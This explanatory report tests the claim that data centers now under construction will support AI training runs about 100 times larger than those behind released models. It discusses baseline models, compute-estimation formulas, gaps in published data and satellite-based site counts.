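# Training compute in data centers under construction, and when the models trained on it should appear

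## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

AI companies train their models in data centers, which are groups of buildings full of specialized chips. A model starts as a very large set of numbers, which the chips adjust repeatedly as they process text and other data. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Companies have increased it steeply from one generation to the next because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier models, the most capable at a given date, grows about fivefold a year.

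More compute requires more chips, which need buildings and electricity. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in a 2026 New York Times article, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, that hundreds of major data centers were under construction in the United States and abroad. Some forecasters conclude from this that the capacity companies are already building will allow training runs about 100 times larger than those behind the models now released. They expect a delay before the results appear, because a site takes a year or more to build and a model takes months to train. If they are right, people who judge AI by today's products are judging models trained on older and far smaller computing systems.

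### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), but many writers use "FLOPs" for both, so it is worth checking which one they mean. Researchers write these very large totals in shorthand, where 5e26 means a 5 followed by 26 zeros. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that much computation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

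Developers train a model in stages. The first and usually the longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then turns the model into a usable product, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes behavior that scored well more likely. Inference means running the trained model, for customers or inside the company. A data center can do all of this work, but a chip running inference for customers can't be used to train the next model at the same time.

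Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the unit by the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979e15 FLOP/s. A site's H100e figure is the combined peak speed of its chips divided by that number. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. The H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is only about 1e15 FLOP/s, so mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two.

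Builders and journalists more often describe a site by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *GPUs power usage in AI data centers* separates the power of the chips alone, of the servers that hold them, of all the computing equipment, and of the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. The main distinction is between IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, and facility power, which is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. A "1 GW data center" may therefore have from about 710 MW to 1,000 MW for computing, depending on whether the company announced facility power or IT power.

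Even IT power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a running list of 99 sites, lists the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e. It lists OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle has a quarter more power but a fifth less compute because the two sites run different chips.

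Operational capacity is what a site can already power and use. Committed capacity also includes sites where construction has started, whether or not the chips have arrived. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction begins and only if completion looks reasonably likely, which excludes much of what companies announce.

### Published versions

The most explicit version comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong. In December 2024 Nesov (2024), in *What o3 Becomes by 2028*, estimated that OpenAI had trained the original GPT-4 with about 2e25 FLOP. He expected training systems of about 1 GW, built during 2025, to start producing models of 5e27 FLOP in 2026, which is 250 times GPT-4. In the comments under *What o3 Becomes by 2028* he set the same 5e27 against the 8e25 or so behind the models then in use, and got a ratio of about 60. He reached it by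 multiplying four factors:

- about 3, for the step from clusters of 30,000 H100s to clusters of 100,000
- 5, for the step from 100,000 chips to 500,000
- 2.5, for the greater speed of the newer chip, Nvidia's B200
- 1.5, for longer training runs

The product is 56. Only two of the factors describe the number of chips. The last factor is a guess about how companies will behave, and it would change if they trained for less time.

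The forecaster Peter Wildeford came closest to the round figure of 100. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Wildeford took this to mean 10 GW training runs, with models "20x-100x larger than GPT-5", and expected the cluster to be running around 2027 or 2028. But the 10 GW was a total for many data centers, with a good part of it for inference, and Wildeford soon withdrew the date, saying he had been confused. "Larger" could also mean either more training compute or more parameters, which do not grow at the same rate. By the rule of thumb in Nesov (2026), *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 100 times the pretraining compute, because the developer also increases the training data.

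At the end of 2025, the software writer Martin Alderson argued in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that the public sees the results of new hardware about 12 months late. He allowed at least a month for a finished chip to come online and at least six more for a training run. The models of late 2025 would then reflect the chips in place in 2024. To project hardware growth, he took estimates of how much advanced packaging capacity each chip designer had booked at the manufacturer TSMC and converted them into computing speed. He calculated that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and nearly fiftyfold between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2026.

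Alderson's totals are unreliable, as he partly concedes by calling them napkin math. He put the 2024 stock at about 36 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 1e18 FLOP, here evidently per second), which is the peak speed of about 18,000 H100s, but Satariano and colleagues give 2.4 million H100-equivalents for March 2024. His sixfold ratio still holds if he made the same error in every year. But it is a ratio between world totals, which include the chips every company uses for inference, and no single model is trained on all the world's chips.

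Epoch AI has compared the computing capacity of single sites with what was used to train GPT-4. It calculated that Stargate Abilene, when complete, should have more than 250 times the computing speed of the machine that trained GPT-4 (about 2e21 FLOP/s against 7.5e18). Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already repeat GPT-4's training about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. An older Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, matched campuses of 1 to 5 GW with much larger training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

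The figure of "two orders of magnitude" looks like a rounding of several estimates, some higher and some lower, and has no single origin that is easy to find. It may also reflect an old expectation that each whole-number GPT model would take about 100 times the compute of the one before, a pattern that GPT-5 broke.

### What can be wrong with it

The ratio depends first on the baseline, the released model with which the future run is compared. Nesov's run of 5e27 FLOP would use 250 times the training compute of GPT-4, 60 times that of the typical model of late 2024 and 10 times that of Grok 4. In his 2026 post, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 1.3e27 FLOP, which would make the same run only about four times larger. The ratio falls across these comparisons because the newer models used more compute, while the future run stays the same size.

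His newer projection starts from Mythos 5 and reaches 2e28 in 2028, a 15-fold increase. It passes a 100-fold increase only between 2028 and 2031. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years, so the phrase "100 times more compute" could describe an ordinary continuation of the trend and means little without a named model and year.

The newest model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A forecaster who uses GPT-5 as the baseline would therefore get a higher ratio from the same data centers than one who uses GPT-4.5.

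The size of the future training run is just as uncertain. A company can use a large site for one enormous run, for dozens of smaller ones, or to serve its customers. Lee's 70 repetitions of GPT-4 could be a single run 70 times the size, but Lee expects larger sites to increase the number of experiments as well as the scale of the final run. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin to have about 5 million each when complete, or 50 times as many. To reach a factor of 100, a company would also have to train for twice as long, join several sites together, or get more out of each chip.

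The claim also needs a date, so that it can be proved wrong. Among the sites in its database in late 2025, Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Training and release take additional time. This delay could explain why some recent models used less compute than their predecessors, which critics took as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that even the richest companies need time to build sites large enough for the next step. This is plausible, but a forecaster who never commits to a date can keep giving the same explanation for years.

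Part of the delay may also be over. Epoch AI now lists two sites with more than 1 GW of IT power. The larger is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, the public has already seen at least some of the growth he forecast in 2024.

Testing the claim takes seven steps:

1. Choose a released model as the baseline, and note its estimated training compute and its release date.
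2. Add up the committed capacity of the company in question, site by site.
3. Discount it for sites that will open late, or smaller than planned.
4. Convert what remains into training compute. This means multiplying the number of H100e by the peak speed of an H100, by the length of the run in seconds, and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a real training run achieves.
5. Estimate the share of that compute which goes into one model, after inference, experiments and other models have taken theirs.
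6. Check whether there is enough training data for a run of that size, and whether the hardware can work together as one system.
7. Add the release lag, the time from a site's first usable capacity to the public release of a model trained on it.

The ratio is the compute left after step 6 divided by the baseline, and step 7 gives its date. Most of the steps are multiplications, so modest errors compound quickly. Someone who is too optimistic by a factor of 1.5 about each of delays, utilization, run length and share will overstate the result about fivefold, for example by predicting a 100-fold increase when the data centers support a 20-fold one.

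## Setting the baseline from released models

Using a released model as a baseline requires a figure for its training compute. Developers of the leading closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, rarely publish one, so outsiders estimate it either from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the length of training. If a developer has disclosed enough for both calculations, the results should roughly agree.

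### Estimating from size and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

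training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B in 2023 for anyone to download. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 1.8e11 × 3.5e12, or 3.8e24 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives the same figure and describes it as roughly a fifth of GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4 at about 2e25 FLOP.

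The formula counts only active parameters. This matters for newer models because many are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Vladimir Nesov's 2026 post on model sizes describes a plausible frontier model of that year with 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, trained on 160 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 1.25e27 FLOP for this model. Using all 10 trillion parameters would give almost eight times as much.

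The formula also covers only pretraining. That mattered little when post-training added little compute, but post-training for reasoning had grown much faster than pretraining by the time of GPT-5, which Epoch AI found when explaining why that model took less compute than GPT-4.5. The formula therefore misses a growing share of training compute.

### Estimating from the hardware

For most closed models nobody outside the company knows the number of parameters or tokens. Estimators then turn to the chips and multiply the same quantities as for a future data center:

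training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time in seconds

GPT-4 is the usual test case. According to rumors that Nesov cites, OpenAI trained it on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 3e14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. He assumes three months of training at 40% utilization and gets 2.1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures for the same cluster, 7.5e18 FLOP/s for 90 to 100 days, give about 2e25 FLOP if utilization was around a third. Both estimates probably come from the same leaked details, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

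This method is easy to apply, but it can easily give a wrong estimate because the result depends on several assumptions. Suppose one estimator assumes 30% utilization, a three-month run and 16-bit numbers, while another assumes 40%, four months and 8-bit numbers. For the same chips, the second estimate will be about 3.6 times as high. All of these values are reasonable, and if a developer discloses only its chip count, estimators can't tell which are correct.

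Nesov's estimates for roughly the same generation of hardware differ by a factor of 2.5. In December 2024 he estimated that the models then in use were trained with about 8e25 FLOP. In 2026 he estimated 2e26 FLOP for a model trained on 32,000 H100s around the beginning of 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from the number format, since in his newer estimates he assumes 8-bit training for every model after GPT-4.

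### The models of 2025

The best documented large models after GPT-4 come from xAI. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 1e26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* called Grok 4's training run the largest to date.

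Developers occasionally give a bound on training compute instead of a specific figure. Willison (2025), a post on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, quotes a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This bound rules out the larger guesses and shows that a leading product of early 2025 could be trained with less than a quarter of the compute used for a rival released in the same month.

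### The models of 2026

Much less information is available for 2026. OpenAI's September launch post for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on dozens of tests but doesn't give the number of parameters, tokens or chips. The company told the press more. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) at the Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) adds that they were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. The article at one point mistakenly calls them 100,000 server racks, which would hold 72 times as many GPUs.

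The number of chips gives a rough estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's article on decentralized training calculated that 3.7 million Grace Blackwell GPUs could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilization. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 of them would perform 1.4e27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, or about 7e26 with 16-bit numbers. These figures only illustrate the likely scale, because OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted, how far above 100,000 the GPU count went, or whether all the GPUs were used for Astra throughout.

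Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would take far more compute to train than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. If Astra was OpenAI's largest run ever, that forecast was right, and OpenAI's newest model is again the one trained with the most compute.

The training compute of GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, is harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* states that the company trained it at the Stargate site in Abilene. This does not establish how much of the site was running at the time, or for how long. Nesov thought GPT-5.5 might have used about 1.3e27 FLOP, or that its base model might reach that total with further training for GPT-5.6.

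His 1.3e27 is mainly an estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. He supposed that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could use about 300 MW of it for pretraining, which is enough power for 200,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% utilization, with 8-bit numbers, gives 1.3e27. He tentatively matched the result to Mythos 5, writing in a comment under *Reevaluating AI 2027*, a LessWrong post about AI forecasts, that his model of 2026 "might be approximately Mythos 5".

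So the number is one forum author's estimate of how much compute a company like Anthropic could probably have used, not a measurement of what Anthropic did use. If the run used 16-bit numbers, the same chips would have performed only about 6e26 FLOP, slightly more than was used for Grok 4. The rough calculation for Astra is close to Nesov's figure, but this is weak support because both assume 8-bit numbers and a run of about three months.

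*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, could not find reliable compute estimates for recent models. The best clue to Mythos Preview's compute was leaked information that it belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models.

| Released model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2e25 | Rahman and colleagues; Nesov gets 2.1e25 | The number of chips is a rumor |
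| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | below 1e26 | Anthropic, as quoted by Willison | Upper bound only |
| Grok 3 (2025) | about 4.6e26 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5e26 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate, rounded |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | about 1.3e27 | Nesov | One forum author's inference; pretraining only; half as much if training used 16-bit numbers |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 7e26 to 1.4e27 | Rough calculation from the GPU count in Axios | Run length, utilization and number format are assumptions |

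The last two rows are already becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led its capabilities index by November 2026. In early December, the top ten items in *Our latest work* included no training-compute estimate for a 2026 model.

### How thin the evidence is

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the data. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, of which 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. All 35 open-weight systems had a training-compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed system in his sample released in 2026.

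Costa chose the systems for his planned analysis, so the sample is not a census, and he lists four known releases that he left out. His paper is also a single-author preprint. He took most of his compute figures from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures. "Missing" therefore means that those collections had no figure, and an inference like Nesov's could still exist. Even so, a forecaster is very unlikely to find a published, documented estimate for a leading model of 2026.

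Earlier data had similar gaps. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that level but lacked confirmed details. Claude 3 was one of the models they couldn't estimate. Of the 70 notable models that Epoch AI counted for 2023, 44 had a compute value. But usable estimates existed then for some of the largest models, including GPT-4, while Costa's sample has no closed models from 2026.

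The gaps also tend to raise the ratio. Costa points out that whether a value is missing depends on the developer, on whether the model is open, and on the date. A careful forecaster who accepts only documented estimates will end up with an older model as the baseline, and older models mostly used less compute. Choosing a well-documented open model may also raise the ratio. In early 2024 the largest of these, Falcon-180B, had used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

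Connecting compute to what models can do poses a similar problem. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time-horizon measurement from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Even a well-founded ratio of 100 would be of little use for predicting how capable the new model will be.

### What one model means

A model's release date does not show when the company did the underlying training. Companies often pretrain one base model and then post-train it into several products. Epoch AI therefore counts distinct training runs. It counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as one run because R1 is a post-trained version of V3.

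Nesov suspects that OpenAI did this on a large scale. He thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on the hardware of late 2023 and early 2024, at about 2e26 FLOP, and that the same pretrained model later became o3 and then GPT-5.1. If so, many people using the newest ChatGPT model in late 2025 had a model whose pretraining was almost two years old. This is the best argument for a low baseline, and it fits the claim that the public judges AI by products of older computing systems. It is again Nesov's inference, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

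### What the choice does to the ratio

Nesov's projected run of 2e28 FLOP for 2028 assumes that a leading company devotes 3 GW to pretraining. Here is that run against four baselines, with the size of run that each would need for a 100-fold increase:

| Baseline | Training compute (FLOP) | A run of 2e28 is | A 100-fold increase needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 1,000 times larger | 2e27 |
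| A model of the GPT-4o class, on Nesov's guess | 2e26 | 100 times larger | 2e28 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 40 times larger | 5e28 |
| A model of the Mythos 5 class, on Nesov's guess | 1.3e27 | 15 times larger | 1.3e29 |

A critic and a supporter of the claim could differ by a factor of more than 60 even if they agreed about every data center under construction.

GPT-4 is the right baseline for claims about a step from one GPT generation to the next. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 100-fold increase in pretraining would need 800,000 H100s running for months, which fits a starting point of about 25,000 A100s, the rumored GPT-4 system. But a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's needs only 2e27 FLOP, and if Nesov is right about Mythos 5, that model already used about 65 times GPT-4's training compute. A 100-fold increase over GPT-4 may come very soon or may have happened already, so it can't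 support an argument that most of the growth is still hidden.

GPT-4 is also a convenient unit, but it can mislead because newer models used far more compute. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, at 16-bit precision. Three months of that would be about 1.4e28 FLOP, which is 675 times the training compute of GPT-4, 27 times that of Grok 4, or about 10 times that of a model in the Mythos 5 class.

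A baseline of about 2e26 FLOP suits comparisons with the models that most people used in 2024 and 2025. Peter Wildeford's forecast of models 20 to 100 times larger than GPT-5 fits this baseline if "larger" means training compute and if GPT-5 used close to the amount that Nesov suggests for GPT-5.1. The forecast would then imply a training run of 4e27 to 2e28 FLOP. This baseline is weak because 2e26 FLOP is no longer near the top of the range. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

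The baseline for "100 times the largest run of 2025" is Grok 4. Epoch AI used this baseline for a hypothetical run of 5e28 FLOP, which would take 10 GW of power. The claim is clear and its baseline is documented. The run would use 2.5 times as much compute as Nesov expects for a 2028 model.

The strongest version of the claim is that the public has not yet seen the results of a 100-fold increase in training compute. Its baseline has to be the largest model released by the time someone makes the claim. At the end of 2026, that is a model at least in the class of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so a 100-fold increase means a future run of about 1.3e29 FLOP. Nesov projects 1e29 FLOP for 2030 and 2.2e29 for 2031, which would put such a run between those two years. Very little of the hardware for it can be under construction now, because his 2031 figure depends on a generation of Nvidia chips that he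 expects companies to install in 2029.

At the end of 2026, forecasters have a documented baseline that is out of date, Grok 4, and a current one that is largely a guess, Mythos 5, so it is safest to give the ratio for both. A run of 2e28 FLOP would use 40 times as much compute as Grok 4 and about 15 times as much as Mythos 5, or about 30 times as much if Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with 16-bit numbers.

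## Counting the data centers being built

After setting a baseline, a forecaster adds up the capacity that companies have committed to. Their announcements are a poor guide. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives 5 GW of IT capacity for the campus that will house Meta's Hyperion data center. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects 1,632 MW by early 2028, and none of it was running in September 2026. Both figures are IT power, but the state describes what Meta plans to build eventually, while Epoch AI counts what it expects from construction already under way.

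### From announcement to running chips

A data center project usually goes through six stages:

1. Announced: a company names a site or a total, as Nvidia and OpenAI did with their 10 GW letter of intent.
2. Contracted: the company signs for land, electricity or the lease of a building.
3. Permitted: local authorities approve the plans. Most sites need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute.
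4. Under construction: crews clear the land, lay foundations, put up the buildings and install cooling.
5. Powered: a building has working electricity and cooling, but may have few chips or none.
6. Chips running: the servers are in place and an AI company can use them.

The stages overlap on a large campus, where one building may hold running chips while crews are still leveling the ground for another.

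A count of committed capacity includes projects only once construction has begun, because many that are announced, contracted or permitted are never built or are built smaller than planned. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that companies will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that about 25% of the planned power will come into use. This is not a measured completion rate, and it is pessimistic, because it appears to count no power from sites that open smaller than planned. But if companies build only half of the proposed sites, and large projects fail as often as small ones, at most half of the planned power will come into use.

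Construction is a much better sign than an announcement, since a company that leaves a finished building empty has wasted billions of dollars. But construction doesn't guarantee that the site will be finished or filled with chips. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion for servers and networking. A company that has started building has therefore committed to less than a third of the cost, and it can still send the chips elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

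Counting by building is useful where the data allow it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects 2,263 MW of IT power at the site by May 2028. The first building, with 369 MW, was already running in April 2026, and the shell of a second one of the same size was almost complete in May. The other 1,526 MW, two-thirds of the total, is planned for nine buildings where crews were still grading the land. All 2,263 MW counts as committed because construction on the site has started, but a forecaster who counts only buildings with a complete or nearly complete shell would include 737 MW.

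### Measuring a site from outside

Companies seldom disclose everything a forecaster needs to know about their data centers, so outsiders have to estimate the rest. The research firm SemiAnalysis does this partly from satellite images but sells its model privately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts that model with Epoch AI's public method, but adds that the published version of that method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images.

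Epoch AI first finds data centers by searching announcements, news, social media and other databases, and sometimes comes across one while looking for another. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land in images of Madison County and found buildings that matched Amazon's in Indiana. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

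Researchers then use satellite images to follow the construction over time. Free, low-resolution Sentinel-2 images show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

Permits provide some details that the images can't show. An air-quality application lists the number of backup generators and the power of each, and it may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Companies often install enough generators to carry the site's full load, but some of the largest sites have far less backup, so the generators' total power can underestimate what the site needs.

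The cooling equipment allows a first estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

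The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity, defaults to 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for all others. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

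Where the chips are known, there is a better method:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers networking and other computing equipment outside the AI servers. One example is Colossus 2, which is owned by SpaceXAI (many sources still call the company xAI). SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a company submits before it sells shares to the public, described three groups of chips with about 210, 220 and 400 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the power of the servers. Multiplying the total of 830 MW by 1.14 gives 946 MW, the page's figure for IT power in June 2026. The cooling equipment visible from above suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so the highest of the three estimates was about 11% above the lowest.

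The filing also gave a total of about 440,000 processors. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision, which makes 1.1 million H100e. Chip counts can be ambiguous, because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and people in the industry often say "GB200" when they mean just one of those GPUs.

For most sites, outsiders don't know which chips are used, so Epoch AI guesses from what the owner had recently bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. It divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, and converts the resulting number of chips into H100e. A wrong guess about the chips can cause a large error. Abilene has almost 60% more H100e per megawatt than New Carlisle, so assuming Abilene's chip mix for New Carlisle would overstate New Carlisle's H100e by that much,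 even if the power figure were exact.

Counting data centers also requires judging which buildings are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes how the researchers did this in Texas. In March 2026, two buildings looked finished from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two already running. A month later the cloud company Oracle, which owns the chips there, said that 200 MW was operational, the equivalent of two buildings. The researchers therefore put the start of the next two in late May. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. It gave no date for the last two, so 206 MW of the current 824 MW figure is an estimate based on how long earlier buildings took.

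### Error and coverage

According to Epoch AI's own analysis, its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the site probably has between about 710 and 1,400 MW. Where the researchers had a reference value to compare with, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of it. This makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they had adjusted it to fit those same values.

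The biggest mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. The researchers once estimated 1.5 GW for Fairwater in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Comparing independent sources helps catch such mistakes. For Abilene, they had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

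Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing capacity to be correct to within a factor of 1.3 for the record-holding sites and a factor of 1.5 for the others.

The count is also far from complete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and, by its own estimate, about 44% of the world's AI compute. The estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The researchers compare the chips at known sites with the chips that manufacturers have sold. At the end of March, they knew of 5.2 million H100e in operation, which was 26% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025.

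The rise from 26% to 46% came largely from finding more sites, so growth in the database doesn't measure growth in the world's data centers. The combined IT power in Epoch AI's list rose from 15.1 GW on November 27, 2026, to 15.7 GW three days later. About 500 MW of that increase came from higher figures for Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which is too much capacity to have been built in three days.

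The missing half matters less for the largest sites, which are the hardest to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) covers sites of roughly 100 MW or more at full size, mostly ones that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the planned capacity in the database should open within two or three years, because companies haven't yet started building much of what will open after that. A low total for 2029 or 2030 is therefore weak evidence of how much capacity will exist by then.

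### The largest sites

The November 6, 2026 ranking listed New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW in operation compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which puts it first. The table combines these newer operational figures with the latest projection for each site.

| Site | Chip owner | User | Operational IT power (MW) | Operational H100e | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned H100e |
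|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 (2027) | 1,824,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 (2028) | 1,746,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 824 (complete) | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,022 (2028) | 1,164,000 |
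| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 636 (complete) | 769,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 369 | 446,000 | 2,263 (2028) | 4,528,000 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | none listed | none listed | 1,750 (2028) | not found |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 | 0 | 1,632 (2028) | 4,143,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta (speculative) | Meta (speculative) | 0 | 0 | 1,133 (2027) | 2,251,000 |

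Some rows are older than others. The operational figures for Fairwater Wisconsin date from July, though no new building was due there before February 2027. The figure for Colossus 2's planned compute dates from August, before its operational capacity increased.

Together the nine sites have about 4.8 GW in operation and should have 12.7 GW by the end of 2028, 2.7 times as much. Their computing capacity should grow about fourfold if Stargate New Mexico gets roughly as many H100e per megawatt as the other sites opening around then. This is a large expansion, but far less than 100 times the hardware already running.

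A ranking of single sites also leaves out companies that spread their chips across many sites. In the June 2026 data from Epoch AI, 13 Google sites together had about 1.7 million H100e in operation, more than any single site in the world, but none had more than about 310,000. A combined total doesn't show whether a company can use scattered sites for one training run.

### How fast the record has risen

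The largest single data center in September 2024 was Colossus 1, an earlier Memphis site, with 100,000 H100e. New Carlisle passed 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. Epoch AI fitted a line through ten such records and calculated in June that the largest site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2's 1.475 million at the end of November falls almost exactly on that line.

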